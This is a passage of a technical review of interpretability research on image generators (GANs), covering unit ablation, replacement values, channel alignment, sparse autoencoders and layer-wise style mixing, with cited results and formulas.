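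To find out what happened to the doors that failed to appear, Bau and colleagues tracked the effect of the insertion through the later layers. They divided the change in each channel by that channel's average activation magnitude so that they could compare layers with large and small activations. The small change at layer 4 grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14 it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky.

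They described this as a later veto on an unsuitable door, and said they could not explain how the later layers suppress the signal. The word "veto" suggests a learned rule that doors belong on walls, but there may be no such rule. An insertion in the sky puts 20 door values next to 492 sky values, a combination that probably never occurred in training, so the later layers may not have learned to turn it into a door. Under either explanation, the effect of the door units depends on their surroundings, so an experimenter can't combine objects and backgrounds at will at this layer.

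### Units behind visual faults

Some units are most active in pictures with visible distortions, or artifacts. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures, out of 1,000, that most strongly activated each unit in layer 4, and within about ten minutes picked out 20 units whose pictures had obvious artifacts. They then generated 10,000 pictures that strongly activated these units and computed the FID between them and 50,000 photographs. Ablating the 20 units lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, whereas ablating 20 random units gave 43.17. Raters who compared the ablated pictures with the originals chose the ablated version 72.4% of the time, against 49.9% when the ablated units were random.

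These scores are for pictures selected for their faults, so the generator's output as a whole presumably improved by much less. If zeroing units damaged pictures regardless of what the units did, zeroing 20 random units as a control should have raised the FID, but it did not.

Bau and colleagues also automated the selection by computing the FID of the pictures that activated each unit most. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were on the hand-picked list.

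A later test of this automatic method gave mixed results. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021), Tousi, Jeong and colleagues labelled pictures from three Progressive GANs by hand and judged 17% of the churches, 39% of the faces and 41% of the bedrooms faulty. For each generator they took 1,000 faulty pictures, applied several corrections, and computed the FID against 1,000 training photographs.

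Their own method trains a classifier to recognise faulty pictures, marks the regions that most influence its output, and ranks units by their average IoU with those regions. The final version goes through the first six layers in turn and weakens the worst 20% of units in each, without necessarily zeroing them. It multiplies a unit's activation by 0.9(1 − d), where d is the unit's fault score from 0 to 1.

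| Correction | Churches | Bedrooms | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 61.17 | 36.16 |
| Random units | 53.43 | 67.46 | 42.10 |
| Units with the worst FID | 40.66 | 48.48 | 44.37 |
| Units that best match faulty regions | 32.82 | 44.93 | 35.40 |
| Weakening units layer by layer | 23.96 | 40.71 | 34.71 |

Ablating the units with the worst FID improved the generated churches and bedrooms but made the faces worse. Ablating random units raised the FID of all three generators, so the 2018 result, in which ablating a random set did no harm, can't be assumed to hold generally.

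Tousi and colleagues also found that several units can contribute to the same fault. The automatic lists of 20 units missed some of the units behind a texture error in church pictures, so the error remained. Zeroing 15 units picked by hand for that error removed it. Making the automatic list longer is a poor remedy. As they ablated more units, a stain in one church picture shrank, but the trees and the building deteriorated, and the FID rose steeply.

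Some of the improvement came from simplifying pictures. In several faces, the correction removed glasses along with the fault. People who viewed the corrected pictures reclassified about half of them as normal. On 100 faulty faces from StyleGAN2, a successor of StyleGAN, an adapted version of the method lowered the FID only from 117.91 to 113.08.

### What zero does to a unit

Setting a unit to zero may not switch it off. Suppose a tree unit has an activation of 5 wherever there are trees and 1 everywhere else. Setting it to 1 everywhere would remove only the tree signal. Setting it to 0 would also lower the unit in the sky and on the walls, to a value it never normally has. Zero is also not the lowest possible value in Progressive GAN, since Karras and colleagues used an activation function that lets negative values through at a fifth of their size.

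Most recent work on this problem concerns language models. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) says that zeroing a component removes both its average output and the variation around that average, whereas replacing the output with its mean removes only the variation. It therefore takes a large effect of zeroing as evidence only that the model needs the component under complete removal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for the model.

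The arithmetic behind this distinction is simple. When the next step in a network is linear, fixing a unit at a constant c has the same effect as deleting the unit and adding c times its outgoing weights to the next layer's biases, as Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, points out. Zeroing is deletion without that correction. Asiaee also derived the constant that does the least damage, using a local approximation to the loss:

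$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s a_s - \sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s}$$

Here a_s is the unit's activation on sample s, and g_s and h_s are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to that activation. Mean replacement is the best choice only under special conditions, such as when the first derivatives are zero and the second derivatives are all equal, in which case the formula gives the mean.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, found the constant by gradient descent instead. They argue that a replacement value can harm a model in two ways. It deletes information that the component carried, which is what an experimenter wants to measure. It can also "spoof" the later layers by supplying false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or as something unlike anything in training. Their optimal ablation keeps the second kind of harm to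 a minimum by choosing

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

where M(X) is the model's normal output on input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and 𝓛 measures the difference.

They compared methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using sentences in which it has to supply the right one of two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much harm as zeroing and 33.0% as much as mean replacement. Most of the damage from zeroing therefore came from the choice of zero as the replacement value. Zeroing also distorted the ranking of components. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.590 with the ranking from a matched replacement, taken from a sentence with different names, compared with 0.907 for optimal ablation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has since included optimal ablation among its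 standard choices.

The percentages can't be carried over to generators, which have a different architecture and task, but the same test could be run on them. An experimenter would look for the constant values for the 20 tree units that change the pictures least on average. Because trees cover a minority of pixels, those constants would probably be close to the units' values where there are no trees. If the trees still vanished when the units were set to these constants, that would be stronger evidence that the units cause trees than zeroing can provide.

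Even a well-chosen constant can produce abnormal activations, because values that are normal individually may be abnormal together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two units whose normal activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but taking the first unit's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Similarly, each inserted door value is typical of a door, but the combination of these values with the surrounding sky may not be typical of anything the generator normally produces.

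Such a combination is harmless if the later layers are unaffected by the difference. Grant and colleagues also built a tiny network to show how it can mislead. They shifted inputs of one class towards another by adding the average difference between the classes, and the network gave the answer they expected. For one type of input, however, it did so only through a unit that was inactive for every natural input of either class. An experimenter who checked only the answer would count this as confirmation. Similarly, a door inserted in a scene generator might appear through a computation that the generator never uses when it produces doors unaided.

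*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids arbitrary constants by giving each neuron the value it takes on an alternative input. The equivalent for generators is to swap activations between two generated pictures. Each value is then realistic, but as the circle shows, the combination may still be unrealistic.

### Why some objects resist removal

Ablating units leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so it can't relearn a lost object, but the rest of the network may still compensate. Other units may already have been producing the same object, or later layers may produce something else from the remaining activations. Pixelwise normalisation can also help hide the loss, because if zeroing some units shrinks the next layer's values, the rescaling enlarges them again.

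*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) describes such substitutions in a generator of faces. Removing a cluster of units linked to brown hair produced blond people, and removing a cluster linked to blond hair produced brunettes. Without the units for teeth, the generator drew smiles with closed lips. Removing the units for eyes as well left a strange dark shape where the eyes should have been. The article attributes this robustness to adversarial training, but nothing indicates that the discriminator ever evaluated images from a damaged generator. A simpler explanation is that photographs of faces include closed mouths and several hair colours, so the later layers can produce a familiar alternative when those units are removed, but they have no such alternative for missing eyes.

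Language models show a related effect, known as self-repair: after an ablation, other components seem to step in. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these components do nothing new. They varied the strength λ of a signal in steps, from +1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each later component contributed to the answer. The contributions followed straight lines:

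$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and in 52 of these the slope was negative. A component with a negative slope opposes the signal even in the intact model, and weakening the signal reduces this opposition. A component that switched on only after damage would stay flat at first as the signal weakened, then rise. A single ablation can't distinguish the two, because it gives only one point on the line, at a strength the experimenter hasn't controlled. The continuous weights α would allow the same experiment on a generator, by turning down its tree units in steps.

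Bau and colleagues suggested that the difficulty of removing an object depends on how optional the generator has learned it to be. On this account, chairs are hard to remove from conference rooms because they define such rooms. Windows are hard to remove from bedrooms because building codes require them, and the generator has learned that regularity. The rival explanation is redundancy, meaning that more than 20 units draw these objects, so the units left after ablating 20 can still produce them.

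Several findings count against a lack of choice:

- A bedroom generator can draw windowless bedrooms if the ablation is large enough, as Radford and colleagues' removal of 200 channels from an older model showed. (A building code governs rooms in any case, and a photograph of a room need not show the window.)
- Tousi and colleagues list "no bed in bedroom" among the faults of the Progressive GAN bedroom generator, so even the object that defines the scene is sometimes missing without any intervention.
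- Eyes are as compulsory in a face as chairs in a conference room, yet ablation did remove them, at the cost of a broken picture.

Dissection also found dozens of table or sofa units in a single layer, which is direct evidence of redundancy. If the conference-room generator has as many chair units, switching off 20 could not be expected to erase the chairs. Whether furniture can be removed also depends on how a network stores it. In *BlobGAN*, Epstein, Park and colleagues (2022) trained a generator that builds indoor scenes from movable blobs of features, and its users can remove furniture from a room.

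Redundancy alone does not explain why windows are easy to remove from conference rooms but hard to remove from bedrooms. A generator that has to draw windows often, and in many forms, may devote more units to them. The regularity that Bau and colleagues pointed to would then cause the redundancy, and both explanations would be partly right. On present evidence, the claim that the generator cannot leave an object out looks wrong for bedroom windows and is undecided for conference-room chairs.

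A method developed for language models could settle the second case. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for backup components by ranking them according to their effect once the main component has been ablated. On GPT-2 small, it scored between 0.941 and 0.974 at identifying the backups, depending on the replacement value (1 would be perfect), while ablating components one at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753. In the conference-room generator, an experimenter would zero the 20 chair units, rank the remaining 492 by how many further chair pixels each removes, and then zero those in order. If the chairs disappear while the room stays intact, they were redundantly encoded, but if they persist until the room itself breaks down, they are tied to the layout. The experimenter would also need to ablate random sets of the same size as a control, because picture quality fell quickly when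 Tousi and colleagues ablated more units.

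## Are single channels the right thing to look at?

Dissection and ablation both treat the channel as the natural unit of a generator, but training doesn't guarantee that it is. A concept may correspond to a mixture of channels, and one channel may contribute to several concepts.

Imagine a layer with only two channels, A and B. Each position either shows a tree or doesn't, and has a brightness between −2 and 2. A tree adds 1 to both channels, while brightness raises A and lowers B by the same amount:

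| Brightness | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, tree | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A, no tree | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B, tree | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B, no tree | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| A + B, tree | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A + B, no tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If trees cover a tenth of the positions and all five brightness levels are equally common, no threshold gives either channel an IoU above 0.20 for trees, but the sum A + B has an IoU of 1. "Tree" is the direction (1, 1) and "bright" is the direction (1, −1), and neither lies along a channel's axis. Dissecting the two channels would suggest that this layer barely represents trees, and zeroing A would change the brightness as well as the trees.

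Every unit in a convolutional layer starts from a weighted sum of all the channels below it, so later layers can use the sum of two channels as easily as one channel alone. Any tendency for properties to line up with single channels therefore has to come from operations that treat the channels separately. In Progressive GAN, the main one is the activation function. Pixelwise normalisation doesn't contribute, because it rescales the vector by its overall size, which stays the same when the axes are rotated. StyleGAN also scales each channel separately, which is another reason to expect properties to line up with channels in that model.

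### Rotating the axes

In their 2017 work on classifiers, Bau and colleagues tested two hypotheses about units that match concepts. The first was that most directions match some concept, so a single channel is no more meaningful than a random mixture of channels. This was the default assumption at the time, because earlier research had found no difference between single channels and random mixtures. The second was that training produces special axes that line up with concepts.

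They used the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, in a version trained to recognise types of scene. Let r be the 256 activations at one position. A random rotation Q turns them into Qr, a list of 256 mixtures. If g stands for the later layers, a network that undoes the rotation before applying them gives exactly the same answers:

$$g'(Qr) = g(Q^{T}Qr) = g(r)$$

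Bau and colleagues then dissected the mixtures of channels as if each were a single channel. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, although the rotation could not change the network's accuracy. Smaller rotations reduced the number of concepts by less.

A network can also learn to use mixtures of channels. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained the last layers of a scene classifier that had an accuracy of 50.3%. Accuracy rose to 51.9% when these layers used the original channels and to 51.7% when they used rotated channels, which are mixtures of the original ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two classifiers, one for scenes and one for objects, and the number of concepts matched to single channels dropped in both.

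The test is good evidence that channels are not arbitrary directions, but weaker evidence that they are the best ones. A random direction among 256 channels puts a typical weight of 1/16 on each, and there is little reason to expect a mixture of so many channels to match trees. Random sampling would almost never find a useful mixture such as A + B, because it is one particular direction. Finding it requires fitting a direction to labelled examples.

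How well channels match concepts also depends on how the network is trained. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which standardises each channel's activations over a batch of images, substantially reduced the number of matched concepts but hardly changed accuracy (50.5%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary training). They suggest that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training. Two generators with different numbers of matching channels may therefore represent the same objects but distribute them differently across channels.

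The rotation test would be easy to run on a generator. An experimenter would rotate the layer-4 activations of a church generator, dissect the resulting mixtures of channels, and undo the rotation before layer 5.

### Single style channels in StyleGAN2

The best evidence for studying single channels in a generator comes from *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020). StyleGAN2 uses w to compute one number for each channel, called a style parameter, which sets how strongly that channel varies. The full-size face generator has 6,048 style parameters for its feature maps and another 3,040 for the steps that convert feature maps into colours.

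Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and used classifiers to label attributes such as smiling and grey hair. They then trained models to predict 31 of these attributes from z, w or the style parameters, and calculated three scores. Disentanglement is high if each input number carries information about only one attribute. Completeness is high if each attribute depends on only one input number. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

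| Predicting from | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| w | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Style parameters | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The attributes are almost equally predictable from w and from the style parameters, as expected, since w determines the style parameters. The two representations differ in how well the attributes line up with single coordinates. The rotation test measured the same kind of alignment in classifiers.

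Wu and colleagues also searched for channels that affect one region of the picture. For each channel they calculated how sensitive every part of the picture is to a small change in the style parameter. They kept the most sensitive area, G, at the same size as the region M that a segmentation network had marked, and computed

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|G \cap M|}{|M|^{2}}$$

Squaring the denominator favours small regions, where a good overlap is less likely to happen by chance. A channel counted as locally active if one type of region scored highest in most of 1,000 pictures and the next most frequent type scored highest at most half as often. This procedure records where changing a channel would alter the picture, unlike dissection, which records where a unit is active.

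| Generator | Locally active channels | Share of all feature-map channels | Most common regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1,871 | 30.9% | Clothes, hair |
| Cars | 913 | 15.3% | Windows, wheels |
| Bedrooms | 421 | 7.8% | Bed |

Most of the channels with local effects were in the middle layers, and none of the 3,040 colour-conversion parameters had a local effect. Individual channels often had narrow effects. For example, four channels for the ear region separately controlled the ear's visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring.

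In another test, Wu and colleagues started from named attributes. For each of 26 attributes, they collected 1,000 faces that clearly showed it, ranked the channels by how consistently their style parameters departed from the average, and inspected the top 30 by eye. Sixteen attributes had at least one channel that controlled them by itself. Grey hair had exactly one such channel, while bangs had several, each producing a different hairstyle. The other ten attributes, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", had none. Single channels therefore seem to control specific visible properties better than broad impressions that involve the whole face.

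The most relevant result for scenes is from bedrooms, where only one channel in 13 was locally active. The criterion excludes channels that change the lighting or rearrange the whole room, so the others may still be interpretable. A style parameter also scales its channel across the whole picture, so adjusting it alone can't change one lamp without changing an identical one.

Changing a single style parameter also produces a combination the generator would not normally use, because the 512 numbers in w determine all 9,088 parameters together. This evidently did not spoil the single-channel edits, but when Wu and colleagues adjusted all the parameters freely to reproduce a real photograph, editing the result tended to produce unnatural artifacts.

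Some less local properties may also depend on few channels. *Generative Fields* (2025) compared ten edits to StyleGAN2 pictures by examining, for each edit, the 50 of 4,928 style parameters that changed most. It concluded that edits to pose and expression depend mainly on a few channels.

### Channels with counterparts in other networks

If a generator's channels were arbitrary, a channel for dogs' noses would be unlikely to have a counterpart in a separately trained image classifier. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) searched for such counterparts by comparing BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and its larger successor StyleGAN-XL with five networks that take pictures as input. Some of the five were trained with class labels or captions, and others on unlabelled pictures.

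The procedure generates 1,600 pictures with one generator and feeds them to the other networks. This produces an activation map for each picture from every unit in the generator and the other networks. To compare two units, the procedure enlarges the coarser maps to the size of the finer ones, then calculates the correlation between the units' activations across all pictures and positions.

A high correlation alone is not enough for a match. A generator unit that is active over the whole foreground might correlate with hundreds of units in a classifier. The procedure therefore keeps only mutual nearest neighbours:

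$$j \leftrightarrow k \quad \text{if } k \in N_5(j) \text{ and } j \in N_5(k)$$

Here j is a generator unit, k is a classifier unit, and N₅ is the set of five units in the other network that correlate most strongly with the unit in brackets. For example, generator unit 12 and classifier unit 80 match only if each is among the five units that correlate most strongly with the other.

To find concepts common to all the networks, the method keeps generator units that have a match in each of the other five. It then applies the same rule within the generator to group units that do nearly the same thing. Around 50 concepts typically remained. For pictures of people holding a tench, a kind of fish, these included the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours, shading and skin tone. Because the method needs no segmentation network, it can find units for properties that have no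 object label.

Few of the thousands of channels in these generators had a counterpart in all five networks. The matching rule also sets no minimum correlation, so the most strongly correlated pair of channels in two networks always counts as a match, however weak the correlation is. Repeating the search after randomly rotating one network's channels would show how many matches depend on the individual channels.

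Matched channels can also reflect context. In a picture of a dog with its tongue hidden, matched channels in StyleGAN-XL and one of the other networks were both active where the tongue would normally be. They could match this way simply because both networks learned to associate dogs' faces with tongues.

*Rosetta Neurons* also edited images by lowering one or two activation maps and then searching for a latent code that produced the altered maps. These edits emptied a beer glass and removed food from a plate. Directly overwriting the units caused artifacts in large, diverse generators. A new latent code changes activations in every layer of the generator, so the latent-code edits are weaker evidence than ablation that the chosen channels cause the object to appear.

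### Do selective channels matter more?

Two arrangements could explain why Bau and colleagues had to ablate units in sets in 2018. Twenty channels might each represent trees separately, or each might contribute a little to a single tree direction while also helping to represent other things. Zeroing all 20 removes the trees in both cases, along with anything else those channels represent.

A different challenge came from research on classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured a unit's selectivity as

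$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its mean over all other classes. A score of 1 means that the unit is active for one class only, and 0 means that it responds equally to all of them.

Morcos and colleagues removed units from image classifiers one at a time and recorded the increase in error. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with this increase (0.095). In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

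"On the importance of single directions for generalization" removed units by setting them to zero. In its CIFAR-10 networks, this did less damage than setting them to their mean activation, but that was not the case in later experiments on GPT-2.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that an average over all classes can hide a large effect on a few. When they removed a unit that matched beds from a classifier for 365 types of scene, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50%. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, when removed, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%.

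Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much ablating it lowers overall accuracy, but found that it is a good predictor of the largest drop in any single class. They also found that ablating randomly rotated directions lowered accuracy on particular classes less than ablating real channels did. This extends the rotation test, which had compared what units match, to the effects of removing them.

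The same distinction applies to generators. A set of tree units might control the trees but have little effect on the FID of all pictures. Bau and colleagues measured the change in tree pixels, which corresponds to the class-level measurement and is the right way to test whether the units control trees.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out a limit that applies to both sides. Ablating single units can show whether a trained network uses its selective units, but not whether it needed to develop them. Penalising selectivity during training can test that. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks trained this way did not need selective units, and that learning selectivity sometimes impaired them. Training a generator this way would test whether it can draw trees just as well without tree channels.

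Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as parts or textures. A unit that responded only to chair legs would help a classifier recognise offices, kitchens and classrooms, so it would have low class selectivity. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether a generator's chair-leg unit is important.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study language models have largely turned from single channels to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

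$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is the strength of that feature, and b is a constant vector. There are usually many more features than channels. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, so most strengths are zero for any given input. In the two-channel layer, an autoencoder could learn a tree feature with the direction (1, 1) and no feature for channel A alone.

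Sparse autoencoders also work on convolutional networks, where each position of the feature map supplies one activation vector. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained them on an image classifier, sampling vectors from ten positions in each photograph.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that this procedure does not always arrive at the same basic features. They trained autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2 small, then moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some additions reduced the reconstruction error, which means that the smaller autoencoder lacked some information. Others increased it because they duplicated features that were already there.

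Larger lists of features also contained some that combined simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions the first had learned, and it split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The penalty on active features encourages such combinations. In the two-channel layer, a tree at brightness 2 has the activations (3, −1). A small autoencoder can describe this with two features, as (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1). A larger one can add a "bright tree" feature that points along (3, −1) and use only that. Both descriptions are accurate, but the penalty favors the second because it uses fewer features. The number of features found in a layer therefore depends partly on the size of the autoencoder, which the experimenter chooses. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and using the one that suits the task. They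 tested only language models, but the same arithmetic applies to GAN activations.

A feature in an image network can be most active away from the content that triggers it, which makes it hard to label by location. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) examined the first 100 features in each layer of a vision transformer, a network that can pass information between distant parts of a picture. In layer 22, about 14% were most active away from the content that triggered them. One feature, labelled "despair" in the paper, was triggered by spilled pills but peaked on a patch of background floor, so an overlap score would have labelled it as floor. The problem may be smaller in convolutional generators, which pass information mainly between neighbouring positions.

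Work on sparse autoencoders for image generators has concentrated on diffusion and related models. EPFL's *Unboxing SDXL Turbo* describes sparse autoencoders trained on feature maps from four parts of a text-to-image model, and *CASL* (2026) uses labelled concepts to align the features of diffusion models with human descriptions. Nobody appears to have published a sparse autoencoder trained on a GAN generator. The closest recent work is *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which builds a concept-based model on StyleGAN's latent codes without a sparse autoencoder.

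Training an autoencoder on a GAN's activations looks feasible. Layer 4 of a Progressive GAN provides 64 vectors of 512 numbers for every picture, and the generator can make as many pictures as the training needs. An experimenter could then dissect the autoencoder's features to find the one that best matches trees, and subtract it from the activations. If this removed as many trees as zeroing 20 channels, with less damage to the rest of the scene, it would be evidence that the generator represents trees as a direction in activation space rather than as a set of separate channels.

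## Changing the latent code one group of layers at a time

In StyleGAN and BigGAN, an experimenter can give some layers the code of one picture and the remaining layers the code of another, then check which features of the result come from which code. This method does not depend on choosing the right channels. Because a layer's code acts on the whole picture, it can also test for control of layout, which the work on single units left out.

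### Style mixing

Karras and colleagues introduced this operation with StyleGAN in 2018 and called it style mixing. They computed w for two random inputs and switched from one w to the other at a chosen layer. On faces, they replaced the codes of picture A with those of picture B at three ranges of resolution:

- Replacing the codes on the 4×4 and 8×8 grids gave the face B's pose, shape, glasses and general hairstyle, but left A's colours.
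- Replacing them on the 16×16 and 32×32 grids changed smaller facial features, details of the hairstyle and whether the eyes were open.
- Replacing them on the 64×64 grid and above changed mainly the colour scheme and the fine texture.

For bedrooms, they reported in one sentence that the coarse codes basically control the camera's viewpoint, the middle codes the furniture, and the fine codes the colours and small details of materials. They judged this by eye from mixed pictures and did not measure it.

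A style can change the camera angle even though it applies the same scale and shift at every position within a channel, because the channels contain different spatial patterns. Raising one channel and lowering another changes which pattern dominates the next convolution, and on a 4×4 grid that can rearrange the whole scene.

Training encouraged the layers to separate in this way. For 90% of the training pictures, Karras and colleagues used two codes and switched between them at a random layer, so the generator could not rely on neighbouring layers receiving the same code. They then tested face generators on pictures made from up to four codes and computed the FID:

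| Training pictures made from two codes | 1 code | 2 codes | 3 codes | 4 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.42 | 8.22 | 12.88 | 17.41 |
| 90% | 4.40 | 5.11 | 6.88 | 9.03 |

Mixed training greatly reduced the damage, but using four codes still doubled the FID, so the layers were not fully independent. Mixed training also made pictures change more abruptly as w moved in a straight line. Karras and colleagues suspected that mixing makes it harder for w to encode properties that span several scales.

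Some separation between layers appears even without training on mixed codes. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) modified a BigGAN trained without mixed codes so that each layer could receive its own z. Its later layers still controlled lower-level style, though they found its layers subjectively "more entangled" than StyleGAN's. *FurryGAN* (2022), a generator based on StyleGAN2 that also outputs a mask of the foreground object, was also trained without mixed codes, and the code in its coarse layers still determined the mask. Mixed training therefore seems to sharpen the separation between layers rather than create it.

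### Scoring, moving the code and scoring again

Yang and colleagues set out in 2019 to measure what "coarse" and "fine" mean in a scene. Their procedure looks for a direction in the latent code that corresponds to a named concept, then checks whether moving the code along it changes the picture:

1. Generate pictures from 500,000 random codes and score them with existing classifiers. One classifier covers 365 types of scene and another covers 102 attributes, such as "indoor lighting". A third model traces the outlines of a room, and a histogram of hues describes the colour scheme.
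2. For each concept, take the 2,000 codes with the highest scores and the 2,000 with the lowest. Train a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, to tell them apart.
3. Take the unit vector n perpendicular to the boundary, called its normal. Move 1,000 fresh codes along it, generate the pictures again and score them again.

The last step, which Yang and colleagues call re-scoring, gives concept i the score

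$$\Delta s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\Big(F_i\big(G(z^k+\lambda n_i)\big)-F_i\big(G(z^k)\big),\,0\Big)$$

Here F_i is the classifier's score for the concept, K is 1,000 and the step λ is 2. Since z has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the step is two standard deviations long. If a picture's score for indoor lighting rises from 0.3 to 0.7, it contributes 0.4 to the average.

To study one layer of StyleGAN, Yang and colleagues replaced z in the formula with that layer's style vector, a linear function of w, and left the other layers unchanged. This is an intervention, so unlike a probe, it can show that moving along a direction changes the property in the picture.

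The max in the formula counts every fall in the score as zero. If four pictures change by +0.3, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.2, the plain average is 0, but Δs is 0.1. A step can therefore have a positive Δs without changing the concept in a consistent direction. Measuring random steps of the same length would provide a baseline. Layers are also harder to compare because a fixed step is a smaller disturbance in a layer whose style values vary widely than in one where they hardly vary.

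### The railroad probe

Yang and colleagues needed the third step because nearly every concept scored well in the second. They trained SVMs for all the attributes on the latent codes of a StyleGAN that generates bedrooms. Even though bedrooms don't contain railroads, the SVM for "railroad" was 72.3% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, and it was the least accurate of them all.

The procedure makes such a result likely. The attribute classifier gives every bedroom a score for "railroad", and the scores differ slightly between pictures. Sorting 500,000 pictures by score and keeping the highest and lowest produces two groups even if no picture shows a track. If the scores depend on something that varies between bedrooms, such as long parallel lines, a linear boundary can partly separate the groups.

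Overfitting can also inflate a probe's accuracy. If 4,000 random codes of 512 numbers are labeled by coin toss, a linear classifier fitted to them by least squares will get about 65% of those same labels right. The 50% baseline applies only to codes that the probe was not fitted to.

Ranking the attributes by SVM accuracy therefore hardly distinguished between them. Ranking them by how often they appeared in the pictures was no better, since it put "no horizon", "man-made" and "enclosed area" at the top. These are true of nearly all bedrooms, so the generator has little to vary. Re-scoring favoured "wood" and "indoor lighting", as well as "cluttered space", which is less common but can be changed.

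Re-scoring does not check whether the concepts are named correctly, however, because the same classifier selects the examples and scores the results. Yang and colleagues found "boating" among the top attributes of a bridge generator and "eating" among those of a kitchen generator. The "eating" result means that the classifier's score for that attribute rose when the latent code was moved. A person would have to look at the pictures to tell whether they gained a dining table or only something that usually accompanies one.

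### What the groups of layers changed

For the layer-by-layer test, Yang and colleagues trained a StyleGAN on a mixture of bedroom, living room and dining room pictures. The model has 14 convolutional layers, numbered from 0, with two at each resolution from 4×4 to 256×256. They put each layer into one of four groups, according to which property had the highest re-scoring results at that layer. They then changed 500 pictures at different layers and asked 20 people which group of layers was the most appropriate for each property.

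| Property | What the classifiers measured | Layers | Grids | People who chose this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Position of a wall corner | 0–1 | 4×4 | 95% |
| Objects | Type of room | 2–5 | 8×8, 16×16 | 90% |
| Attributes | Qualities such as indoor lighting | 6–11 | 32×32 to 128×128 | 85% |
| Colour scheme | Distribution of hues | 12–13 | 256×256 | 75% |

If each person gave one answer per property, these percentages represent 19, 18, 17 and 15 people. The 25% who disagreed about colour all chose the neighbouring group of layers. The study supports the order of the groups but can't confirm the exact boundaries between them, because people chose among groups that Yang and colleagues had already defined.

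Two further tests show that the choice of layers matters as well as the direction. When Yang and colleagues moved the code towards more indoor lighting in all layers, the furniture changed too, but when they moved it only in layers 6–11, the lighting changed and the objects stayed the same. They also took one direction for each of the four properties and applied it in layers 0–1. Only the layout changed, even when the direction was for lighting or colour. This is stronger evidence than the re-scoring curves, because a difference in the size of the disturbance alone would not confine the effect to one kind of property.

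Härkönen and colleagues also found that the effect of a direction in w depends on which layers it is applied to. They found directions without classifiers, using principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which w varies most. In a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the second component turned the head and changed the person's apparent gender. When they applied it only to the first three layers, it turned the head with fewer other changes.

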